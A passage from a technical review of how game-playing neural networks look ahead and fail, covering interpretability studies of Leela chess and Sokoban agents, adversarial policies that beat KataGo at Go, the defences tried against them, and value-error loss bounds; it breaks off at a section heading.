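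Their first method was activation patching. They made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that spoiled the winning move for the large network but hardly affected the small one's output. They then ran the large network on the original position, but replaced one square's activations in one layer with those from the changed position. If the output shifts, that square held information the choice depended on. About two-thirds of the way through the network, replacing the activations of the square where the third ply lands (h4 in the example) had an average effect equivalent to cutting the winning move's probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from that square, the changed square and the first ply's destination, the most influential square had an effect equivalent to a cut from 50% to 37%.

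Jenner and colleagues next used ablation, which means disabling part of a network to see what gets worse. One attention head often carries information from the third ply's destination back to the first ply's destination. They set this link, one of about 1.5 million in the network, to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%. Disabling the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect.

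Finally, they trained a probe, a small separate model, to predict the third ply's destination from the network's activations. Its accuracy was 92%, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights. The 92% partly reflects how they chose the puzzles, since each has a single best line and the network solves all of them. The probe also shows only that the information is present, while the evidence that the network uses it comes from patching and ablation.

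For a player facing traps, the crucial ply is the second, the opponent's reply. Patching the reply's destination had no comparable effect, which Jenner and colleagues suggest may be because the replies in these puzzles are usually obvious. They also followed only one line per puzzle, so they didn't test whether the network compares several. A network could use its own planned follow-up in this way and still overlook a refutation.

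*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh plies. The same attention head appears to carry information back from these later moves. Probe accuracy fell for moves further ahead and was low for the seventh ply, though still better than with random weights. This fits the decline in BT4's accuracy on longer mates.

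Cruz also looked at 609 puzzles in which the network was split about evenly between two good moves. Disrupting the third-ply destination in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, which suggests that its choice depends partly on where the moves lead. The opponent's replies again had no clear direct effect, although probes could read some information about them. Cruz concludes that these methods can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The distinction would matter most in unfamiliar positions, where a learned sequence of moves may seem to fit but fail because of one detail.

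### Plans in Sokoban networks

Researchers have described internal lookahead in more detail in networks that play Sokoban. The player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one push into a corner can create a dead end. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a search program or a built-in model of the rules. Its three layers run three times before each move, and it carries its activations over to the next move.

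A probe could predict, for each square, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. These predictions traced routes from the boxes to the targets. Bush and colleagues then designed levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the activations to erase the short route and mark the start of the long one. Edits to the last layer made the player walk the long route in 98.8% of cases and push a box along the long route in 80.6%. Edits of similar size based on random probes did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases.

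In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out how a similar network builds its routes. It extends them square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and delete the last few steps, so another route can take over. The researchers found the routes in 59 of the network's 96 memory channels. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to 37 of them, chosen at random, reduced it by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 channels that don't hold routes.

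This network works out consequences step by step and abandons routes that fail, so it does look ahead. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that the network's plan predicts its actions about 50 steps in advance. It also found that the network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute. This is harmless in Sokoban as long as the player doesn't push a box. Leela's network can't gain time this way, because a chess player can't pass and the network has the same 15 layers for every position, however difficult.

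### Winning moves that the last layers drop

A network may find a winning line and still not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examined the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues had studied, and found thousands of puzzles in which the winning move ranks first in a middle layer but not in the output.

The part of the network that computes move probabilities normally receives only the last layer's activations. To get a full set of probabilities from each earlier layer too, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek switched off everything the later layers would add, kept those layers' rescaling steps, and fed the result to that same part. They didn't train a new model to read the activations, so the probabilities can't reflect chess skill that such a model had learned by itself.

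The readings also make sense as chess. In one puzzle, the early layers ranked captures highest, a middle layer ranked a queen check highest, a later one ranked a rook move highest, and the final output was the correct knight sacrifice.

Sandmann and colleagues selected puzzles in nearly the same way as Jenner and colleagues, but looked for those in which some middle layer ranked the winning move first and the final output didn't. They also required the network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% after the earlier moves had been played. This produced 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. Forgetting is also common in less selected puzzles. For the 10,000 puzzles that Ruoss and colleagues used, the reported recovery rates imply that about 40% of the network's failures were forgotten puzzles.

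With this many layers, the winning move could sometimes rank first by chance, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier lookahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. Of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for patching, 85.9% showed signs of lookahead, by a standard that a random square would meet 5% of the time. In the 2,068 of these where the second-to-last layer still ranked the winning move first, they then cut the attention link that Jenner and colleagues had identified. The winning move lost first place in 29.9% of them, compared with only 9.8% when they cut all the other links in the same attention head.

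These tests show that lookahead was active in most forgotten puzzles and that the winning move depended on it in many of them, but not that the network had calculated the solution in all 8,648. The 29.9% is a minimum because the information can travel by other routes, though some of the remaining moves may have come from simpler pattern recognition.

About 87% of the puzzles with forgotten moves involve a sacrifice, and 45.6% end in checkmate, about half of those within two moves. In 68.3% of cases, the network replaced the solution with a quiet move, one that isn't a capture, check or sacrifice.

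In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's own value estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move the network chose. The player's estimated chance of winning averaged 21.6% in the puzzle position and 75.6% after the winning move. So the value estimate usually doesn't reflect the win until the program tries the move. This helps explain why comparing the values of the positions after each legal move fixed so many of the policy's failures in the tests by Ruoss and colleagues.

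Forgetting a winning move can also lose the game. When a sacrifice is the only good move, a quiet alternative can lead into a trap. In these puzzles, the network gave on average 27.0% of its probability to moves that Stockfish scored as more than two pawns worse for the player, and only 16.9% to the solution.

### Testing the safe-play explanation

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play. To test this, they used four scores from an old version of Stockfish: the safety of each king and the threats each side makes. They calculated how much each layer's preferred moves would change these scores. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while late layers put more weight on protecting the player's king and reducing the opponent's threats.

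This correlation doesn't show that caution causes the forgetting, so the researchers tried steering, which means adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the network's activations. They found the pattern that increases the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats and subtracted it at the second-to-last layer. This raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4% on ordinary puzzles that they hadn't used to set the steering strength. Random patterns helped much less. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, excluding the few also in the ordinary set.

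This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but it has limits. Every puzzle has a winning move, often a sacrifice or a check, so steering towards aggression should help even when no layer had found that move. It did solve about a third of the ordinary puzzles of this kind. Steering fixed 519 puzzles but broke 129 that the network had previously solved. In real games, where most sacrifices are bad, the balance could be worse, as it was for the network that Miłosz and colleagues trained only on puzzles.

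BT4's missed mate in one, which Lin and colleagues also linked to excessive caution, supports the same conclusion, but it is a single position. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks but tested the cause in only one.

### Training and search on forgotten puzzles

The network seems to have learned a preference that suits ordinary positions and applied it to the forgotten puzzles, where it doesn't fit. Because the policy was trained to imitate an AlphaZero-style search and not to solve puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues checked whether the training procedure was at fault by running the training search on every forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1% of its visits went to the winning move, so training on these positions would have pushed the network towards the solution.

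Search during play also recovers most of the winning moves. The table shows how often Leela played the winning move in the forgotten puzzles when its search used the policy from the last or second-to-last layer. With one trial, Leela plays the policy's top move, so the last layer scores zero by definition.

| Trials | Policy from the last layer | Policy from the second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|
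| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

Just eight search trials recover more than half of the moves. The last layer usually still gives the winning move a noticeable probability (the median is 15.9%), so the search soon tries it. The move's value estimate then rises, so the search visits it more often.

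### What the last layers add

Removing the last layer because of these failures would be a mistake, since it greatly improves play overall. Sandmann and colleagues held a tournament between players that each used the top move from a different layer. Ratings rose slowly through the middle of the network, from 993 after the sixth layer to 1117 after the twelfth, and then quickly to 1356, 1670 and finally 2268. The last step alone adds 598 points, which corresponds to scoring about 97% against the previous layer's player.

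Even on these tactical puzzles, the last layer corrects more moves than it spoils. It replaced the second-to-last layer's right move with a wrong one in about 3,800 of the forgotten puzzles, but corrected that layer's wrong move in about 5,500 of the solved ones.

The last layer does much more than encourage caution, so the safe-play habit can't account for all 598 points. Still, the habit probably helps on average, because most sacrifices in ordinary games lose material for nothing, though it fails in the rare positions where a sacrifice works.

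### Inferring behaviour from an internal mechanism

The forgotten puzzles show that a network with a lookahead mechanism won't necessarily avoid every danger it can foresee. The mechanism can affect the output in every position and still be outweighed in some. Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that the network solved, which was reasonable for showing that lookahead exists, but meant they couldn't learn how often something else overrides it. The Sokoban plans strongly influence behaviour, yet edits to the box routes in the last layer still failed in about a fifth of cases, possibly because the edits were imperfect or because other factors influenced the choice of move.

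A network that plays the wrong move may still have found the right one internally, so failing a test is weak evidence that a network lacks the ability being tested.

Average results would not reveal the problem either, since the layer that causes the forgetting also makes the network far stronger. A better test would focus on positions where calculation and habit are likely to lead to different moves, such as those where the only good move is a sacrifice. The layer readings might help a program find such positions during play. If the last two layers give different top moves, the program could run a short search before choosing. This would trigger a search in at least 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles, but also in 23.3% of the solved ones, and perhaps more often in quiet positions with several reasonable moves.

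Sandmann and colleagues expect overrides to be more visible in models that run without search, because nothing corrects the output. They cite similar findings in language models. When the prompt included false examples, researchers could read the correct answer from middle layers, but later layers replaced it.

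## Traps that training never visited: the attacks on Go programs

A short search recovered most of Leela's forgotten moves, because the value estimate usually rose once the program tried them. In Go, attackers have found positions where the value estimate stays wrong until the loss is almost complete, and even millions of search trials often fail in these positions. One large capture can decide a game of Go, although researchers had expected the game to have few shallow traps.

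### Traps that depend on the learner

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Whoever then controls more of the board wins.

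Whether a lost position works as a trap depends on both the player who has to avoid it and the opponent. A trap's level doesn't show how hard it is to notice. A person who can count liberties will see without any search that a group with two left is in danger. A network has to learn something equivalent to counting from its training games. If those games hardly ever test a certain kind of group, the network can misjudge it badly, even when the position looks simple to people.

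Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned through AlphaZero-style self-play. They estimated that the network they attacked, which they called Latest, plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human with about 128 or more search visits per move.

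### Training a network to beat one opponent

Wang and colleagues kept KataGo fixed and trained a second, much smaller network to beat it, whereas in self-play both sides learn. The attacker started with random weights and learned only from its own turns, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than copy it.

The attacker also used a modified tree search, which chose the attacker's moves in the usual way but took KataGo's replies from KataGo's policy network. This search keeps a plan that an ordinary search would reject because of a good reply, provided KataGo is unlikely to play that reply. The method requires the ability to run KataGo's network on any position, but not access to its weights.

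An untrained attacker would lose every game against a superhuman program and learn little, so training started with early versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker improved. For the most successful attack, the researchers then raised KataGo's search budget step by step to 131,072 visits.

### The premature pass

The first attacker beat KataGo's Latest network, playing without search, in 1,047 of 1,048 games after using 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training. It secures one corner and leaves scattered stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo is dominant. Human players would agree that those stones are dead and remove them before counting. Under the computer rules used in these games, they mostly stay on the board, and the area around them doesn't count for KataGo. When KataGo passes, the attacker passes too, which ends the game with the attacker ahead.

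KataGo had trained on these rules, and the researchers had turned off its options for human-style scoring. In a sample of 250 games, its value estimate after its last move was always a winning chance above 99.5%. On average it predicted a win by about 135 points, but it was one move away from losing by 86.

KataGo's pass leads to a level-1 trap, which even a shallow search can find, and at 32 visits Latest stopped losing to this attack.

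The researchers also wrote a patch that stops KataGo from passing until its only legal moves are inside territory it can't lose. The patched version won all 1,000 test games against the passing attack. But in some standoffs, whichever player moves first loses stones, so the right move is to pass. The patched program has to play instead. Another attacker learned to set up these standoffs.

### The cyclic attack

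Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the patched program. The attacker places a small group in an area KataGo controls, and KataGo surrounds the group with a connected ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside, fills its liberties and captures all of it. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere.

In one analysed game, KataGo estimated its winning chances at above 90% before move 10. The attacker began its encirclement at move 74, and for more than 100 moves KataGo could have escaped with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. After move 189, it could no longer escape. In most games with this attack, KataGo's estimate stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

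The table shows how often the cyclic attacker won, using 600 visits per move itself.

| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest, patched | no search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Latest | no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Latest, patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Latest | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Latest | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Latest | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

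With only 50 games, the attack's true win rate at ten million visits could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%. Even so, the attack clearly still works against a search that takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The attacker is a poor Go player in general. It ranked as a novice over more than 2,300 games on a public server, and it lost to a researcher who was new to the game. Wang and colleagues cite this as evidence that the attacker exploits a specific weakness in KataGo rather than being a stronger player.

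People can use the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the attack from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against a leading KataGo bot. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, although a human professional would almost never lose with that advantage. The same approach worked against Leela Zero, another self-trained Go program, at 100,000 visits. The attacking network, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against a third program, ELF OpenGo.

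An early and much weaker version of KataGo resisted some of the attacks better than Latest did. The team's Go expert thought this was because the early version often made unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save the group. A preference for safety made Leela miss winning moves in the chess puzzles, but a similar habit here protected a network that probably couldn't detect the danger either.

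### Why the network misjudges rings

David Wu, KataGo's creator, proposed an explanation in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mostly passes information between neighbouring points. It could count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. This works if the group has ends, but in a ring the totals can keep going round and count the same liberties more than once. A ring with 6 liberties would appear to have 18 after three circuits, and so look safe.

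Wu found that editing the position to break the ring removes the misjudgement, even when the group inside stays surrounded. Wang and colleagues made similar edits by changing one or two stones. The best move stayed the same and the score hardly changed, but many KataGo networks evaluated the original and edited positions very differently. This is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error. The repeated counting is more speculative, and Wu put the chance that the account is broadly right at over 70%.

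### Why more search helps slowly

Averaging many leaves cancels a network's errors, as AlphaZero's developers hoped, only if those errors are largely independent. Suppose every leaf evaluation has the same error b, plus independent noise with standard deviation σ. The mean squared error of an average over N leaves is

b² + σ²/N

Averaging more leaves reduces the second term but not the first. On a scale from −1 to +1, a 99% chance of winning is +0.98. If the position is lost, its true value is −1, so b is 1.98, and averaging a million such leaves does not reduce it.

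The search gets the right value only if it reaches the capture, or a position where the network recognises it. Nothing directs the search there, because the moves that threaten the ring don't look dangerous. If most moves lose the ring, one refutation isn't enough, because the other losing moves still look like certain wins until the search refutes them one by one. A user in the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS* reported that in one of these positions, KataGo gave every move on the board at least 50 of its first 10,000 visits.

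Wang and colleagues took ten positions where KataGo had made its decisive mistake at 1,600 visits and repeated the search with more visits. KataGo found a winning move in two positions at 5,000 visits, in five at 50,000 and in eight at 500,000. More search does help, but fixing eight of the ten mistakes took about 300 times as many visits as the original search.

These positions came from an attacker that had trained only against KataGo versions with up to 256 visits. The final attacker set deeper traps. In its wins against KataGo at ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to avoid it, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions it had lost at one million visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

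A participant in the same forum thread expected search to work well once the network evaluated rings at least partly correctly, because search would then only have to correct the remaining errors. The obvious remedy was to train the network on rings.

### Defences and new attacks

Beginning in December 2022, Wu had 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games start from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won only 5.9% of games against the new network without search, and none of 400 when the network used 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new networks, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

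Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They attacked later official KataGo networks, which had trained on more ring positions. They also ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new KataGo. Finally, they trained a Go program with a transformer, which can combine information from distant points on the board within one layer. They trained new attackers against each defended program. The table shows results for the cyclic attacks that held up best against search.

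| Defended program | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Official KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| Official KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% |
| Transformer program | – | 78% |

A different attacker produced the higher figures for May 2024, so they aren't evidence that KataGo's defence got worse. That attacker builds a larger, more oblong ring, and its training took 9% as much computation as KataGo's.

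Each defence worked against the attacks it was trained on. During the nine rounds, KataGo quickly learned to beat each new attacker in over 95% of games. But the final version still lost to attacks that used slightly different rings, although people find all of these attacks about equally easy to defend against. It had also become weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the original network when both used 4,096 visits.

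Search protected the defended programs from some attacks. One attacker, trained with 5% of the computation used for the nine-round version, beat that version in 81% of games at 512 visits but in only 4% at 4,096. This supports the forum participant's prediction for that attack, but the results at 65,536 visits are evidence against the prediction for other attacks.

Tseng and colleagues also found a "gift" attack, which doesn't involve rings and beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits. KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones in a position where KataGo then needs to capture one back, but the rules forbid that recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position. One of the attacker's dead groups then comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks such forbidden moves.

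Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, mixed transformer layers with convolutional ones and reduced an existing attack's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. The results of the nine rounds suggest that an attacker trained against the new network could succeed much more often.

### Developments in 2025 and 2026

There seems to be no published test of a newly trained attack on a KataGo network later than May 2024, so it is unclear whether current versions are still vulnerable.

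KataGo lost a match to Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, in July 2026. Shin lost the first game and won the next two, as 권 reported in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (2026). Shin started each game with a two-stone handicap and had five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

In the second game, Shin chose the Flying Dagger, an extremely complicated opening that Wang and colleagues had listed as a known weak point of Go programs. KataGo had already trained on many variations of it, though. According to 羊城晚报, another reason for the choice was that the long opening sequence fills much of the board and leaves KataGo less room to catch up. 信報財經新聞 described the third game in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) as a steady contest for territory without a fierce middle-game fight. Shin apparently won by protecting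 the handicap, not by setting a trap. Shin, the best player in the world, won two of the three games with two extra stones. Under different conditions, Pelrine could use the cyclic attack to beat a KataGo bot even after giving it nine.

Researchers have found similar gaps in other games. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) tested a self-trained player in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks work together. It scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with a partner trained to expose its weaknesses. The method used to train the partner is designed to exclude simple sabotage, so the player probably scored low because it had learned only a narrow way of playing.

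### How self-play leaves errors uncorrected

Training reduces the average error over the positions that occur in it. In simplified form, it minimises

Σ d(s) · e(s)²

where d(s) is the share of training positions in state s and e(s) is the network's error there. If d(s) is close to zero, even a huge error has little effect on the total.

Wu estimates that large rings not already safe for other reasons occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games. Suppose a program loses every such game and wins half of the rest. At a frequency of 0.1%, its overall win rate is 49.95% instead of 50%, which lowers its Elo rating by about a third of a point, too little for anyone to notice in a tournament.

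Self-play can also hide the error. If the network rates a ring as safe, its owner has no reason to defend it and the opponent has no reason to attack it. The ring survives and its owner often wins, which appears to confirm the estimate. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu adds that naturally occurring rings often have enough liberties to survive anyway, so even the few relevant games seldom expose the mistake. More generally, self-play stops visiting lines that both sides avoid, so any errors that made them avoid those lines go uncorrected.

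Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But actual training covers only a tiny part of the game.

Early results from KataGo's defence support this explanation. Two months after Wu added ring positions to the training games, the network's predictions had changed dramatically in many of them. But lack of exposure can't explain everything, because the May 2024 network had trained on rings for well over a year and still lost to new ones. It had probably learned to handle particular rings without learning a correct general rule. The transformer program had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the likely cause. However, they didn't test a strong program trained in any other way.

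Go programs also misjudge some common positions. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and the outcome can depend on a stone dozens of moves away. Beginners learn this early, yet programs have got it wrong even with thousands of trials per move. KataGo avoids the problem because its developers added a separate ladder calculation to the network's input. So a program can make a serious misjudgement even without a gap in its training, because the network may be poor at calculating the answer.

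### Reaching these positions without an attacker

An attacker makes these failures far more common. Without one, the situation that causes them arises in fewer than one game in a thousand, but with one, it decides nearly every game. One could therefore object that the failures matter only if someone is trying to cause them.

But rings also form by chance. A notable case comes up in top professional play every few years. Before anyone built an attacker, Wu had found that ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero misjudged these rings. A program will probably never face the problem in a hundred games, but could face it hundreds of times in a million.

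Ordinary opponents can find other gaps without a specially trained network. When the transformer program played against professionals, Ryan Li beat it with a pattern it handled badly. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the program won a rematch in which Li agreed to avoid that pattern.

Even an opponent with no skill can sometimes beat a network that plays without search. In tests by Wang and colleagues, an older KataGo network without search lost every game to a program that played random legal moves and passed only when that would win the game. Latest, also without search, lost 45% of its games as Black to a program that played randomly around the edge of the board. Strong players never play like this, so the networks had seen little of it in self-play. Searching with four visits per move prevented most of these losses.

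A change in starting conditions can have a similar effect. Ruoss and colleagues' network played much worse from the shuffled starting positions of Fischer random chess, although nobody chose those positions to exploit it.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches directly for situations where an agent does badly, without training an opponent. Finding a failure this way doesn't show how often it would come up in ordinary play.

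Traps that still work against a search of millions of visits are much less likely to arise by chance. The cyclic attacker learned to set them only after long training against KataGo with large search budgets. A program that doesn't search can be beaten by much simpler traps that arise by accident.

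## Which features of an environment turn small errors into large losses

KataGo lost to rings because a ring looks like any other safe group, endangered rings were rare in self-play, and a player can't get a captured group back. Training would probably have corrected KataGo's estimate of a ring's safety if endangered rings had been common, and the mistake would have done little harm if players could easily rebuild a lost group.

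The same reasoning applies to learned value estimates and policies in general:

1. Training makes estimates accurate on average over the states it visits.
2. Some states have true values very unlike those of states that look similar.
3. Such states are rare in training.
4. The agent cannot repair one wrong choice there.
5. So a good average score does not bound the loss.

The conclusion is modest because it doesn't cover how often the agent reaches such a state. Suppose a value estimate mistakes a certain loss (−1) for a certain win (+1) in one state in every 10,000 and is exact everywhere else. Its average error is only 0.0002, but an opponent who can reach one of the misjudged states in every game will always win.

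### Objections to the premises

Developers can train on dangerous positions more often than they naturally occur, as Wu did with rings. But they have to know which positions to add, and new attackers won with rings of other shapes. The errors may not even be small to begin with. Singh and Yee, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, noted that there were few guarantees that training would produce accurate value estimates.

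Whether two states look similar depends on the network, so a trap for one network needn't be a trap for a better one. No position in Nim, for example, would mislead a network that had learned the game's formula. But a network like BT4 has to distinguish positions in a fixed number of layers, and its accuracy fell as forced mates got longer. Some distinctions probably take more steps of calculation than one pass through the network provides.

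A state that is rare in training can still cause large losses in use if an opponent steers towards it, if starting conditions change, or if the agent makes so many decisions that it will eventually get there by chance. Even a total loss there hardly matters, though, when training and use draw on the same states and little depends on any single game. About a tenth of the sampled chess positions contained a shallow trap, so traps in general aren't rare. But a particular kind of trap can be rare, and so can games in which the opponent punishes the mistake.

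The hardest objection to answer is that irreparable mistakes should be the easiest to avoid. Farahmand's *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* considers two actions whose true values differ by some gap. If both estimates are off by less than half the gap, they still rank the actions correctly, and the errors do no harm. When one move wins (+1) and the other loses (−1), the gap is 2, so each estimate can be off by almost 1. In Farahmand's example of an agent walking along a chain of 500 states, the loss from wrong choices shrank almost in proportion to the square of the estimation error.

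This is reassuring about small errors, but KataGo's estimates for lost rings were off by about 1.98. A wide gap makes a wrong choice less likely and increases the loss from making one.

### How much a greedy choice can lose

The classic guarantee assumes that the value estimate is within ε of the true value at every state, since a small average error is not enough. It also assumes that the agent acts greedily, taking the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted estimated value of the next state.

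Take the state where this agent loses the most compared with perfect play, and call that loss L. Let a be the best action there and b the one the agent takes. Since the agent prefers b, its score must be at least as high as a's. The estimate after a may be too low by ε and the estimate after b too high by ε. Both count one step later, so the discount factor γ shrinks them, and b can be truly worse by at most 2γε. In the next state the agent loses at most L again, also discounted. Therefore

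L ≤ 2γε + γL

and solving for L gives

L ≤ 2γε / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound on the loss is 1.98. If the agent can earn up to 1 at every step, values go up to 100, so a loss of 1.98 is small. In a game whose only reward is +1 or −1 at the end, the same loss is almost the whole difference of 2 between winning and losing.

*Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023), a set of course notes, calls the bound probably loose, and for most problems it must be. But in one small example, the loss comes very close to the bound. An agent can leave its present state without penalty, or stay with a penalty of 0.0197 per step. Nothing further happens after it leaves, so both states have a true value of 0. Their estimated values are +0.01 for the present state and −0.01 for the other. Leaving then scores −0.0099 and staying scores −0.0098, so the agent stays forever and loses 1.97 in total.

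This agent loses value slowly and, unlike an agent caught in a trap, could stop the loss at any time. No single decision loses it more than 2γε, or about 0.02. A trap that turns a win into a loss lowers the value by 2 at once, which is possible only if some estimate is off by about 1 or more. With ε = 1 the bound is 198, far more than an agent can lose in a game. The classic bound is therefore useful only where estimates are good everywhere, which rules out environments in which the network misjudges a trap.

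We usually can't measure ε, the largest error in the estimates, because that requires knowing the true values. But Singh and Yee show that if updating every estimate once by looking one step ahead changes none of them by more than δ, then ε is at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a largest change of 0.0001 guarantees an ε of 0.01 or less. This guarantee requires checking every state. In the middle of a ring attack, KataGo's estimates before and after a move were wrong in the same way, so a one-step check there would have shown almost no change.

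Singh and Yee also warn that a small discounted loss can hide complete failure. Suppose the agent's only reward is 1, for reaching a goal 500 steps away. With γ = 0.99, that reward is worth about 0.007 at the start. An agent that steps into a dead end loses that amount, which is less than the estimation error of 0.01 in the example above. The bound would still hold, but the agent would never reach the goal.

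### Adding exact lookahead

Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, treat h-step lookahead as a greedy choice based on improved estimates. The program first updates the estimates h − 1 times by looking one step ahead, and then chooses greedily. Each update multiplies the largest error by γ at most, because the old estimates now count one step later. After h − 1 updates, the error is no more than γ^(h−1) · ε. Putting this in place of ε in the greedy bound gives

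2γ^h · ε / (1 − γ)

The table uses the same γ and ε as before. The last column gives the number of lines a full search would have to examine with only two actions per step.

| Steps of lookahead | Bound on the loss | Lines to examine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.81 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 0.73 | about 10^30 |
| 500 | 0.01 | about 10^150 |

By this measure, lookahead brings little benefit for the computation it takes, since ten steps lower the bound by less than a tenth. A falling bound is still consistent with lookahead pathology, because the bound is only an upper limit and the actual loss can rise while the bound falls.

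The formula also assumes an exact model of what each action does. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) adds terms for errors in the model and for a search that misses the best plan. It also divides by 1 − γ^h instead of 1 − γ, which fits a planner that carries out all h steps before replanning. For h = 100, with an exact model and a perfect search, its bound is about 0.012, compared with 0.73 from the earlier formula. Replanning at every step has a worse guarantee because the agent can repeatedly give up reward to approach an overvalued state and then switch plans, much as DeepMind's chess network delayed checkmate by switching between winning plans. In practice, replanning at every step is often better because it lets the agent react to surprises.

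### Why reaching an end state does more

In the formula, every line ends in an estimate that may be wrong by ε. A forced loss that minimax has followed to the end of the game involves no estimates, so neither ε nor γ affects the result. This holds even in chess, where γ is effectively 1 and the bound is infinite.

So the same ten plies that reduce the bound from 1.98 to 1.81 can rule out every move into a level-9 trap. A nine-ply search may still score the losing move at +0.98, and only the tenth ply changes that to −1.

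*Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains the benefits of lookahead differently. It treats one-step lookahead as a step of Newton's method, which solves equations by repeatedly correcting an estimate. When the starting estimate is good, the error left after a step shrinks much faster than in proportion to the error before it. This may help explain why AlphaZero with search is so much stronger than its network alone. But an estimate that is wrong by 1.98 isn't a good starting point, and in that case only a true result is sure to help.

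### From average error to loss

Researchers have also derived bounds from average error, but these require training data that cover every state the agent might reach. Farahmand measures coverage by dividing the probability that a policy visits each state by that state's probability under a reference distribution. The measure, C, is the discounted sum of the largest ratio at each future step, taken for the worst-case policy. In problems with two actions, the expected loss is at most 4C times the average absolute error.

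In Farahmand's theorem, the reference distribution contains the states an optimal player visits. An optimal player in a winning position never moves into a lost one, so lost positions reached only by mistake have zero probability in that distribution. A player who blunders does reach them, so the ratio of that player's probability of reaching them to their reference probability is infinite, and so is C. A broader set of training states can make C finite but still very large. For the rings that KataGo's attackers build, the ratio is about a thousand or more.

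A wide gap between winning and losing moves doesn't improve Farahmand's guarantee when only the average absolute error is known. The bound then falls only in proportion to the error, whereas it falls faster than the error if the largest error or the average squared error is known. A small average absolute error can include a few errors large enough to rank a losing move above a winning one despite the wide gap.

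*A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) extends this kind of analysis to neural networks that use a predictive model to choose actions. The bounds still depend on coverage. Kolomeytsev also constructs a case where errors in the scores used to compare actions keep the loss above zero.

### Fatal and recoverable errors

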